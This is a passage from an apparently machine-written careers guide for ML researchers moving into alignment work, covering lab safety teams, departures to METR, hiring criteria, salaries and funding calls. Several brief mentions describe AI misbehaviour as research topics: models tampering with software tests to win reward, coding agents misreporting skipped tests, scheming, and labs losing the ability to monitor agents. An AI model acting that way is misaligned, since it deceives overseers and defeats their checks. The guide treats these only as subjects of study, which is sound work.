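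Critics reply that a safety team under a research chief has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. I think both sides are right about different jobs, but one researcher may have to do both. That researcher needs the cooperation of the people training a model to change how it is trained, but also needs enough independence to risk annoying them by recommending against its release.

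Google DeepMind now shares its work on severe risks with many teams across Google, but it also kept a central alignment team, so its example doesn't show whether embedded work can replace a separate team. Shah and Farquhar are also describing their own team's strategy. A researcher considering an embedded post should ask who sets their priorities, who reviews their performance, and what happens if they think a model isn't ready.

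### Short stays and moves the other way

Some people move into a safety role and soon leave it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025 he had joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He was at Anthropic for about six months, according to Obsolete's dates, but they don't show whether he lost interest in alignment or left for another reason. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines.

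Internal transfers also go in both directions. Candela left Preparedness to become what he called an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team, 11 years after he had last contributed code. He apparently wanted hands-on work, which a safety manager may get as little of as any other manager.

Madry has moved both into and out of safety work. He is an MIT professor on leave who joined OpenAI in 2023 and led Preparedness until the company reassigned him to AI reasoning in mid-2024. In May 2026 he left to focus on making AI more useful to people. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he announced in October that he was returning to OpenAI to work on safety. He said AI progress had entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked him to return and work on the pace of progress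 and how it should affect the company's strategy. That is AI safety work in the broad sense, but it may involve little alignment research.

Madry's return is the clearest public example of a lab moving an ML researcher towards safety after the incidents of summer 2026. There is little sign of a wider move into alignment. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers, but to security, reliability and privacy. Better security can help contain a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't change the agent's goals. Labs rarely announce internal transfers, so the lack of other public examples is only weak evidence that few researchers have moved.

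### The argument over working inside a lab

In late August 2026, the safety researchers Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left for METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He would count it as a win if AI progress continued at its present pace instead of accelerating. But he doubts that politicians will act while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, where a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

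Engels had enjoyed his job at Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express (2026). At METR he plans to continue working on alignment by studying where misalignment comes from in training, whether current safeguards are sufficient, and whether researchers are on track to solve alignment. A researcher who leaves a lab loses access to its unreleased models and internal tools, but can still do a good deal of alignment research.

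Yoshua Bengio's October 2026 open letter asks more people to make the same choice. Bengio concedes that lab employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also quotes Jacob Coxon's description of former colleagues at Anthropic who were almost resigned to the race and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

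Benton describes the dilemma as insiders face it. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The first risk is hard to test. A lab can fill a vacancy, but the replacement may be less able or less willing to object. Anyone who believes good safety researchers are scarce must also believe that leaving makes a difference, for better or worse.

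Joe Carlsmith makes the most detailed case for joining a lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and principles of its Claude models. He is at least as worried as the people who have left. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

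Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably doesn't do more harm than good, though he is less sure than he would like. Even if it did, he thinks that wouldn't settle whether he should work there, because what counts is the effect of his own work. A lab can do alignment research on frontier models and publish it, or give regulators credible evidence of danger. He admits he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business, which is a large concession because a warning matters most when acting on it is expensive.

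Carlsmith supports restraint, including a global halt to building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. But he argues that a halt mostly gives people more time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make the systems safe. People inside the labs can also help bring restraint about by supporting regulation or documenting dangers, though some people think safety-minded researchers should concentrate on restraining the labs from outside.

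He has less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. He was more concerned about his freedom to speak. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval for public writing about his work there but could otherwise write freely in his own name, and he says that losing this freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. A researcher joining from outside can negotiate such terms before signing a contract, but someone transferring within a lab has usually signed one already.

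Financial incentives are harder to deal with. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in the company when his work might suggest that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value. This protects his standard of living but doesn't remove the incentive, because a person who can afford to lose money would still prefer to keep it.

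Other commenters disagreed about what the post as a whole supported. One thought it fully justified not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. His argument rested partly on personal fit, because he thought he was especially well placed to help write Claude's principles. That part applies to an ML engineer only if they have a comparable reason to think they would be unusually useful.

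The question of how freely safety researchers can speak became more urgent at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the cause was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

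OpenAI denies that raising safety concerns played any part in the three employees' dismissals. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information, but it has not disclosed the specifics, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. All three worry that the dismissals will make their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

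METR could investigate the attack only because OpenAI invited it in, and it relied on an OpenAI employee to answer technical questions. If many cautious staff left, outside auditors would have fewer people to ask. But insiders who can't speak to auditors without fearing for their jobs lose one of the best reasons to stay.

Most of this argument concerns people joining or leaving a lab, and Irpan did neither. He moved from robotics to safety within Google, which didn't add to the company's staff unless it then hired another roboticist. The objection that a newcomer gives the lab their talent is weaker here, because Google already had his. Researchers who would stay at their lab anyway only have to compare the safety job with their current one, though someone persuaded by Bengio would compare it with resigning.

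## How employers weigh earlier papers and industry work

A researcher who doesn't work at a frontier lab, or whose lab has no opening on a safety team, has to apply from outside. Their CV may list papers on other subjects, or years of engineering on ordinary products, but no alignment research. Some employers don't mind this, others rule such candidates out, and teams at the same employer can differ. Hiring managers also say they rely most on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, which few newcomers have.

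### What job postings ask for

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a job running alignment experiments on topics from scalable oversight to AI control. Applicants should have significant engineering experience, some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research. Papers count in an applicant's favour, but formal credentials aren't required. A job board's copy from the end of June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), lists the same criteria as the January version.

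Other labs ask for even less safety background. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role is open to people with no earlier safety or alignment work, including those who only recently decided that the subject matters. Google DeepMind lists safety research only as a preference for its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) position.

Outside the labs, the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited for two alignment-related teams in the first half of 2026. One listing, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring of AI systems still work as the systems become harder to read. The other, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was for its Alignment Red Team, which searches frontier models for misalignment. The nonprofit FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing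 describes a more senior research job.

| Role | Asks for | Counts as a plus | Says it does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Significant engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety | Papers; language models; reinforcement learning; large shared codebases | Formal credentials; every listed skill |
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | Strong research engineering, ML engineering or similar; able to run vague projects from start to finish | No separate list | Earlier safety or alignment work |
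| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Bachelor's degree or equivalent; three years in software or ML; work with research teams | Safety research on frontier systems; training large models | No such statement |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency (scientists) | Hands-on research with language models; good public work of some kind; able to supervise AI agents | Alignment evaluations; interpretability; a programme such as MATS | All of the pluses |
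| AI Security Institute, Alignment Red Team | One substantial safety, security or alignment project on frontier models; a year of professional Python | First-author papers at top venues; professional alignment work | All of the pluses |
| FAR.AI, Research Scientist | Able to take over an alignment agenda and explore new ones | PhD or several years of research; a senior role in ML projects; new alignment ideas | A conventional background |

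The items in the "asks for" column are stricter requirements for some employers than for others. Google DeepMind calls its list minimum qualifications, and the Alignment Red Team calls its list essential. Anthropic says only that people who match its list may be a good fit, and it encourages others to apply too.

The institute's two teams judge applicants' past work differently. The Model Transparency team accepts papers, blog posts or other visible work as a track record, and is open to people with broader experience of frontier language models. The Alignment Red Team requires a finished project in safety, security or alignment. Someone with one thorough safety project and no papers would meet that requirement, but a postdoctoral researcher whose only work was ten first-author papers on machine translation would not.

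OpenAI's teams differ at least as much. OpenAI asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience for its *Researcher, Alignment* role, and emphasises hands-on work training, evaluating or debugging large models for *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. According to one job board's summary, its *Researcher* role in robustness and safety training requires at least four years in AI safety, which would exclude almost anyone changing field. An applicant who doesn't qualify for one OpenAI role may still qualify for another.

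Employers seem to insist on doctorates less than they used to. In 2022, DeepMind required a PhD for Research Scientists but not for Research Engineers, according to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Google DeepMind's listing *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) accepts equivalent practical experience in place of a PhD, even though the post is very senior. It requires six years of relevant ML work and at least one paper at an ML conference or journal. The paper can be on any ML subject, and five years of safety work is preferred but not required.

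### Whom employers hire

A job posting describes the people an employer will consider. If 300 applicants meet the minimum requirements and two get jobs, readers can learn very little about those two from the requirements.

The evidence on actual hires is mostly anecdotal. In the 2022 guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote that people with PhDs tended to fill the jobs that involve leading research, even at organisations that did not require one. He could also name ten people without PhDs who led research and clearly deserved funding. 80,000 Hours had seen exceptionally talented people move in from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but gave no number. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and top universities, but not how many.

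Individual cases are easier to find but not very typical. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists Bowman as the leader of an Anthropic group working on alignment and AI welfare, so a long record of NLP papers can lead to a senior alignment job. But he had studied neural language models since 2012 and was already well known. OpenAI had approached Scott Aaronson, and Alex Irpan was already at Google. All three were in a stronger position than someone who sends a CV to a recruiter.

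### What hiring managers told MATS

MATS, which runs a training fellowship, has twice interviewed employers about what they look for. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. They described three types of worker. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result, Connectors link theory with experiments to open new lines of research, and Amplifiers know enough about the research to manage the people and projects around it.

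Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments. Small organisations also wanted Iterators. Most of them had been built around the ideas of their founder, a Connector, and had little need for a second. Organisations with more than about ten people needed Amplifiers more.

According to yams and colleagues, nearly all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as fast-working engineers in industry or academia, although an outside hire could need six months or more to learn the subject. They also wrote that, of two postdocs who had spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality was the better Iterator. By that rule, a paper on any ML topic helps a researcher coming from mainstream ML.

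That rule had become somewhat less useful by the end of 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work of running experiments. Employers also learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

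Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, and a bad hire is expensive, so employers look for someone who needs little supervision from the start. This ought to favour a researcher with ten years' experience over a recent graduate, provided the employer believes that the researcher will still be able to work independently in a new subject.

Both studies summarise impressions from interviews without reporting how many people held each view. MATS also benefits from the conclusion that employers need to see people work under a mentor for some time, because its fellowship provides this. The conclusion is still believable, because people who share an office with a candidate for months learn things that aren't on a CV. The forecasts are less well supported. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression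 was that the three types were still useful and the emphasis was shifting.

Researchers who have managed people should feature that experience prominently in their applications. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting Amplifiers, who are strong at managing people, was an easy gain for the field. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), 80,000 Hours also calls for more mid-career professionals, because it expects organisations that delegate work to AI to depend on experienced managers to oversee the results.

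### What a paper from another field shows

Suppose an applicant's best paper is about teaching a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects. An employer can infer that the applicant has finished a long project, and can judge how careful the experiments were, for instance by checking whether the team tuned the older methods as thoroughly as its own before comparing them. The paper is also evidence of how well the applicant writes, unless a co-author wrote it. But if it has eight names on it, nobody outside the team knows who had the idea or who found a serious bug.

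The robotics paper is much weaker evidence about how the applicant would choose an alignment problem. Roboticists had already agreed that grasping unfamiliar objects was worth studying and on what counted as a successful grasp. An alignment researcher may have to start from a threat model and decide alone what to study and how to measure success. The AI Security Institute wants scientists on its Model Transparency team to write well-motivated proposals, choose productive directions and find flaws in claims that a system is safe. A first-rate robotics paper might reflect good choices by the applicant or by a supervisor who supplied the topic, and it won't show whether the applicant can criticise a safety claim.

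Outsiders often can't see industry work. An engineer may have kept a huge training system running for years and be unable to show anyone the code. This is a disadvantage with employers that ask for public work, as the Model Transparency team does. A blog post about a small experiment could therefore help such an engineer more than it would help an academic who already has plenty of public work.

### Notes, interviews, trials and references

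To learn what CVs leave out, the Google DeepMind alignment team strongly encourages applicants to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*). This is particularly important for people whose previous jobs had no obvious connection with extreme risks from AI, who need to explain why they want to change field. The team wants colleagues who accept that AGI might come soon and that it could threaten humanity's existence.

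Anyone can claim to believe this, so a note is more convincing if it names a specific problem and describes what the applicant has already tried. Farquhar and Shah ask for blunt, simple language and say that real reasons do much better than "corporate waffle".

Applicants who pass the CV screen have a short interview designed so that extensive practice won't help much. A fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews, and very few reach the last stage, where they meet possible teams. Candidates may use coding agents without limit in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. This may suit experienced engineers. People MATS interviewed said senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and correct it, while juniors often accept the result and later have to rewrite it.

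The AI Security Institute also uses a technical assessment, a research interview and a behavioural interview. A research interview can directly test how a candidate chooses problems, for example by presenting a claim that a model is honest and asking what experiment could disprove it. But an hour-long interview is too short to find out whether someone will notice, three weeks in, that their own project isn't working.

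Employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some of them suggested four-week work trials for a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether somebody works well in one organisation's setting. These trials would also let employers screen four or five times as many people. An applicant who has led projects for years already has some evidence of independence, so four weeks might be enough to answer an employer's remaining questions. The main obstacle for these applicants is getting a month off work.

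References take less of the applicant's time, but the right person has to write them. Hiring managers complained to MATS that "every professor says their students are brilliant." They gave far more weight to references from known safety researchers, who can compare the candidate with others they have supervised in the same kind of work. MATS would like every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A researcher from another field may not have such a mentor but may have a former co-author who has since moved into alignment, and that person's opinion could count for more than a letter from a famous department head.

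### Three CVs and one posting

These three people are invented, but the criteria come from Anthropic's Alignment Science job posting. The first is a robotics researcher with eight years in industry and a few papers. The second is an NLP postdoc who has 15 papers and writes most of the code for them alone. The third is an engineer who builds systems for running language models and has never published anything. None of their CVs mentions safety.

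| Criterion | Robotics researcher | NLP postdoc | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant engineering | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Some empirical AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some familiarity with safety research | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Plus: papers | A few | Many | None |
| Plus: language models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plus: reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
| Plus: large shared codebases | Yes | No | Yes |

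The robotics researcher is closest to a complete application and should first do one small alignment experiment with a language model. They might train an open model with a reward for passing software tests and measure how often it tampers with the tests instead of fixing the code. This uses their knowledge of reinforcement learning and fills both gaps in their column. The write-up can be a blog post, since they already have papers and would gain little by waiting a year for another at a conference.

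A sixteenth NLP paper would add almost nothing to the postdoc's CV. Anthropic prefers people who like fast collaborative projects to those who like long solo ones, and the CV suggests that the postdoc is in the second group. Joining an alignment project that other people started, and writing code that they have to review, would help more. Contributing to Inspect, the evaluation framework that the AI Security Institute names in both its postings, would be a modest start. Working with an established alignment researcher would be better because it could also lead to a reference that employers trust.

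The engineer needs to finish a research project. A sensible first one is to reproduce a published alignment result, then check whether it holds for a different model. In 2022, DeepMind said it would probably be interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. This was a good test of engineering, but a reproduction is weaker evidence now that AI agents write much of the code. The engineer should therefore explain their own decisions in the write-up, such as which number looked wrong and how they found the cause.

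A different posting would change the order. All three could apply to OpenAI's Agent Safety team immediately, although the robotics researcher would have to show that they understand frontier models. The Alignment Red Team would turn all three away until they had completed a substantial safety project, and a weekend experiment wouldn't count. The engineer could not get Google DeepMind's senior post without publishing a paper.

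### Fellowship or direct application

A training fellowship can strengthen an application mainly by giving the applicant a mentor whose opinion employers respect. Bowman, for example, mentors for MATS, so a fellow who impressed him would have a reference from someone who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The postdoc would probably gain the most, but the engineer might benefit too if they can't find a research project any other way.

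A fellowship is less useful to someone who wants to put safety methods into production. MATS found that frontier labs rely heavily on their own engineers for these jobs, because the work takes years of industry experience and people can't study it outside a lab. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Rohin Shah, the work on Shah's team also now needs more software engineering relative to ML research, although conceptual ability and research taste still matter. An experienced engineer who wants such a job should apply to the labs directly.

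Fellowships also look for people who are nearly ready. In 2024 the research phase of MATS lasted ten weeks, while learning to contribute usually took years, so yams and colleagues thought it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Selecting this way makes a programme's job placement record hard to interpret. If 70 of 100 fellows find work in the field, but 50 of those 70 would have found it anyway, the programme has made a difference to 20 people. Stronger candidates are more likely to be among the 50.

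A mid-career researcher also gives up more pay than a student does. Someone who earns $250,000 a year would lose about $48,000 during a ten-week fellowship, less any stipend, and $125,000 during six months of full-time study. A PhD takes four to six years, which is hard to justify for someone who already does research and is applying to employers that accept equivalent experience.

Applying directly costs little because applicants can keep their jobs during the process, which usually takes at least a couple of months at Google DeepMind. Anyone who already meets the stated criteria should normally apply first and consider a fellowship if they don't get interviews. An applicant should skip the direct application only when the posting requires something they clearly lack, as the Alignment Red Team's does. The robotics researcher could run the small experiment in the evenings and apply without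 leaving their job.

Experience doesn't make the move simple, however. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience who described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. Seniority alone evidently hadn't given them many opportunities. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications, and ML researchers probably have an easier time because they bring more of the necessary skills.

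How a researcher's pay changes with the move depends mainly on the employer. Anthropic raised its advertised range from $315,000–$340,000 in January to $350,000–$500,000 in June, and OpenAI offers $380,000–$500,000 for the Agent Safety job. Google DeepMind lists $174,000–$253,000 for its research engineers, with a target bonus of 15%. All three labs also offer shares in the company. The British government's AI Security Institute expects to pay most people who join its Model Transparency team £85,000–£95,000. Base salary makes up only about half of that, and the institute adds a pension contribution of nearly 29% of the base. With much the same CV, the robotics researcher on $250,000 could get a large rise at Anthropic or take a large cut at the institute.

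## Redirecting a university lab

Professors who want to do alignment research can also stay where they are and change what their lab studies. They don't have to persuade a hiring manager, but the change usually affects several doctoral students, who need papers, a thesis and eventually a job. A tenured professor can go back to the old topic if the new one doesn't work out, but by then a student may have spent two years of a doctorate on it.

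### What a lab risks

US universities typically grant or refuse tenure, a permanent post, after about six years, based largely on papers, grants and letters from outside experts. An assistant professor who switches to alignment in the fourth year can have trouble getting strong letters, because experts on the old topic haven't read the new papers and alignment researchers have seen only one or two.

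Existing grants also keep a lab on its current topic. An agency paying for work on medical images will expect papers about medical images, and the students it funds have to write them.

Reviewers may not know alignment research. Someone who mostly reviews papers on image classifiers will want to know which benchmark score went up. A paper showing that coding agents misreport skipped tests may have no score to raise, and the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the threat is plausible or the result is new. The six-month delay after a rejection matters more to a student with two papers than to a professor with eighty.

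The move's effect on a student's job prospects depends on the job. Frontier labs and government institutes hire for alignment, but a department that wants a computer vision lecturer may think a thesis that is half vision and half alignment has too little of either.

Reputation also matters. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the feeling to suspicion of someone who wants to recruit you to their religion. She also calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" now and thinks academia has no shortage of students for it. Students choosing an adviser can be drawn to the field even if the senior professors who vote on tenure are suspicious of it.

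### What usually happens to scientists who change topic

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how a paper's impact depends on its distance from its author's earlier work. It compared the journals each paper cited with those the author had cited before, and treated a smaller overlap as a larger pivot. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The analysis also covered patents, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* (2025).

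An assistant professor who wrote 25 papers before the tenure decision could therefore expect about two hits by staying very close to their previous work (25 × 0.074 = 1.85) and about half a hit by moving as far from it as possible (25 × 0.022 = 0.55). Few ML researchers would move that far to reach alignment, so these figures are the ends of the range.

People who make large pivots may differ from those who don't. Some leave a topic because their work on it was going badly, and their later papers might have done poorly on any topic. But the COVID-19 pandemic gave scientists a reason to move that had nothing to do with their earlier results, and Hill and colleagues still found a penalty. They also found it across fields, career stages and funding arrangements.

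### How much money it takes to change direction

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, sets aside money for a narrow topic (*The Elasticity of Science*, 2020). *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives brain tumours in children as an example of such a topic and puts the usual sum at $2–3 million per call.

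An algorithm scored how similar each funding call was to a scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared often in both. Myers then looked at who applied. Whether a scientist applies to a poorly matched call shows whether they think the money is worth the trouble. He could use many such choices, adjusted for the number of likely competitors, to estimate how much money makes up for a given distance between a call and a scientist's earlier work.

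Redirecting a scientist takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of an early version of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The appendix to Myers's paper shows how small such a move is. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The team would want a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding before it chose the average project over the close one.

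Myers estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a change of 30%, which is common in the data. That is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Similarity also influences the decision to apply far more than money does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

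Myers also measured the effects of winning a grant by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A grant for alignment research could similarly lead a lab to publish alignment papers for several years without switching to the field permanently.

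Targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost.

### Why alignment may be different

Myers's measurement includes the cost of equipment, and single instruments in biomedical labs often cost more than $100,000. An NLP lab that moves into alignment keeps its processors and much of its code. Its researchers still have to learn a new literature and may not enjoy it, so switching still has a cost, but $4 million is probably far too high an estimate for most ML labs.

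NIH staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to encourage work on topics that scientists have neglected. Alignment is no longer such a topic. The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for a 2025 funding round, according to its report *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some came from people already in the field, but the rest applied without being offered four times their usual budget.

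The pivot penalty is harder to dismiss, though its size for alignment is uncertain. Researchers in most ML subfields cite papers from the same few conferences, so a measure based on where cited papers were published could count a move from computer vision to alignment as small, even if the researcher had to learn a new way of choosing problems.

Growth also makes citation counts harder to compare. If a field publishes 100 papers a year and each cites 30 from the year before, the average paper gets 30 citations. If the field doubles to 200 papers next year, this year's papers will average 60 citations without being any better. This helps early entrants to alignment when their papers are compared with all AI papers, but not with other alignment papers. The number of safety papers has grown quickly, and nobody knows how long that will continue.

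Staying in a subfield also has risks, since better general models can make its problems much less interesting within a few years. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a safety method works. Still, the advice from both studies to move a short distance seems to apply. A professor of uncertainty estimation has less to learn and less to lose by studying when a lie detector should report low confidence than by taking up agent foundations.

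### Conference papers and fast posts

Alignment researchers often publish informally, on preprint servers or the web forum LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world." Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects AGI within two years may not want to spend time writing.

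A university lab can't rely entirely on informal publishing, because tenure committees and thesis examiners count conference papers. Informal publishing also has a scientific drawback. Some NLP researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in ML venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write ML papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. These are reasons of convenience, and they don't show that the research is better off without outside reviewers.

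Peer review in ML has serious faults too. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, one of the largest conferences, has condemned the practice in its ethics guidance. A paper on a new subject can easily get a reviewer who hasn't read it.

A lab can mostly avoid choosing between conference papers and forum posts. It can post a preprint when it submits to a conference, if the anonymity rules allow, and write a short forum post about it for alignment researchers. The post brings comments within days from people who know the threat model, and the conference paper counts toward the student's publication record. The paper should also cite the older NLP or robustness work it builds on, which helps with reviewers and answers the complaint that alignment research reinvents existing ideas.

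Academics may be especially useful where the field has accepted its own findings too quickly. A critique described in the publication Transformer looks at research on scheming, the study of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. It warns that the field may repeat the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and read too much into the apes' behavior. A lab with no stake in whether a model is scheming could build a reputation by running experiments with better controls.

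### Computing power and model access

No university can train a frontier model. Transformer puts the requirement in 2025 at more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. But few alignment experiments require training one, since an API or a small open model is often enough.

Krueger says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that their work seems less relevant without that access. The gap seems smaller than they fear, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Even at OpenAI, many employees can't open up the newest model.

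Some company employees have access to the weights of frontier models, as Irpan and colleagues did for their experiments on Gemini. A professor should ask whether each project needs that access. If it does, the lab can look for a co-author at a company or choose another project. If it doesn't, concern about access shouldn't keep the lab out of the field.

### Who pays for academic alignment research

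The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations, universities and researchers working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the listed topics.

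The UK's AI Security Institute runs an international fund called the Alignment Project. Recipients can also get computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment team, according to *The Alignment Project*, which gives the range of the fund's 2025 awards. The institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* makes smaller awards of £50,000–£200,000.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, issued a 2026 funding call on the science of trustworthy AI, which includes work on why models learn goals that fail in new situations. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* lists the call's terms, and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* lists those of a separate Schmidt call on interpretability. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* covers a joint call with Google DeepMind, the British agency ARIA and others.

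| Programme | Amount per project | Terms | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety research | Many sizes, from API credits to seed funding for an organisation | Open to newcomers | 2025 call |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Computing credits and expert support | Closed; a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | One to three years | Deadline 17 May 2026 |
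| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000–$1 million | One to three years; overheads of at most 10% | Deadline 26 May 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and others, multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000 or up to $1 million | Risks from many interacting agents | Deadline 8 August 2026 |

A professor who starts looking in October 2026 has missed every dated deadline in the table and will have to wait for new calls. The AI Security Institute expects to run more academic grant programmes. Coefficient Giving also has a programme, with grants averaging about $300,000 according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, but it funds work to build up the field, such as career advice, and doesn't suit a lab that wants to run experiments.

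National science agencies play a smaller part. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, supports the Alignment Project, as do ARIA and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Elsewhere, a professor can sometimes fit an alignment project under an established heading such as robustness or interpretability.

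The limit on overheads, which pay for buildings and administration, may matter more to the university than to the lab. If a university normally adds 55% to research costs, a project with $500,000 in research costs brings it $275,000 in overheads, but a 10% limit reduces that to $50,000. A head of department might reasonably ask who will pay the difference.

Competition for funding is severe. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its more than 800 applicants, or at most 7.5%, although about 59% of the 101 shortlisted applicants were funded. The process was fairly quick. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first deadline was 10 September 2025, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to complete their proposals with a research sponsor, and decisions were expected by 19 November.

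### Depending on a few funders

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised another Alignment Project round for that summer. By August it considered a similar programme unlikely that year. A professor who had admitted a student counting on money from the summer round would have had to find other funding.

Applicants to a different Coefficient Giving programme, on using AI for forecasting, had less warning. Its *Request for Proposals* closed to applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

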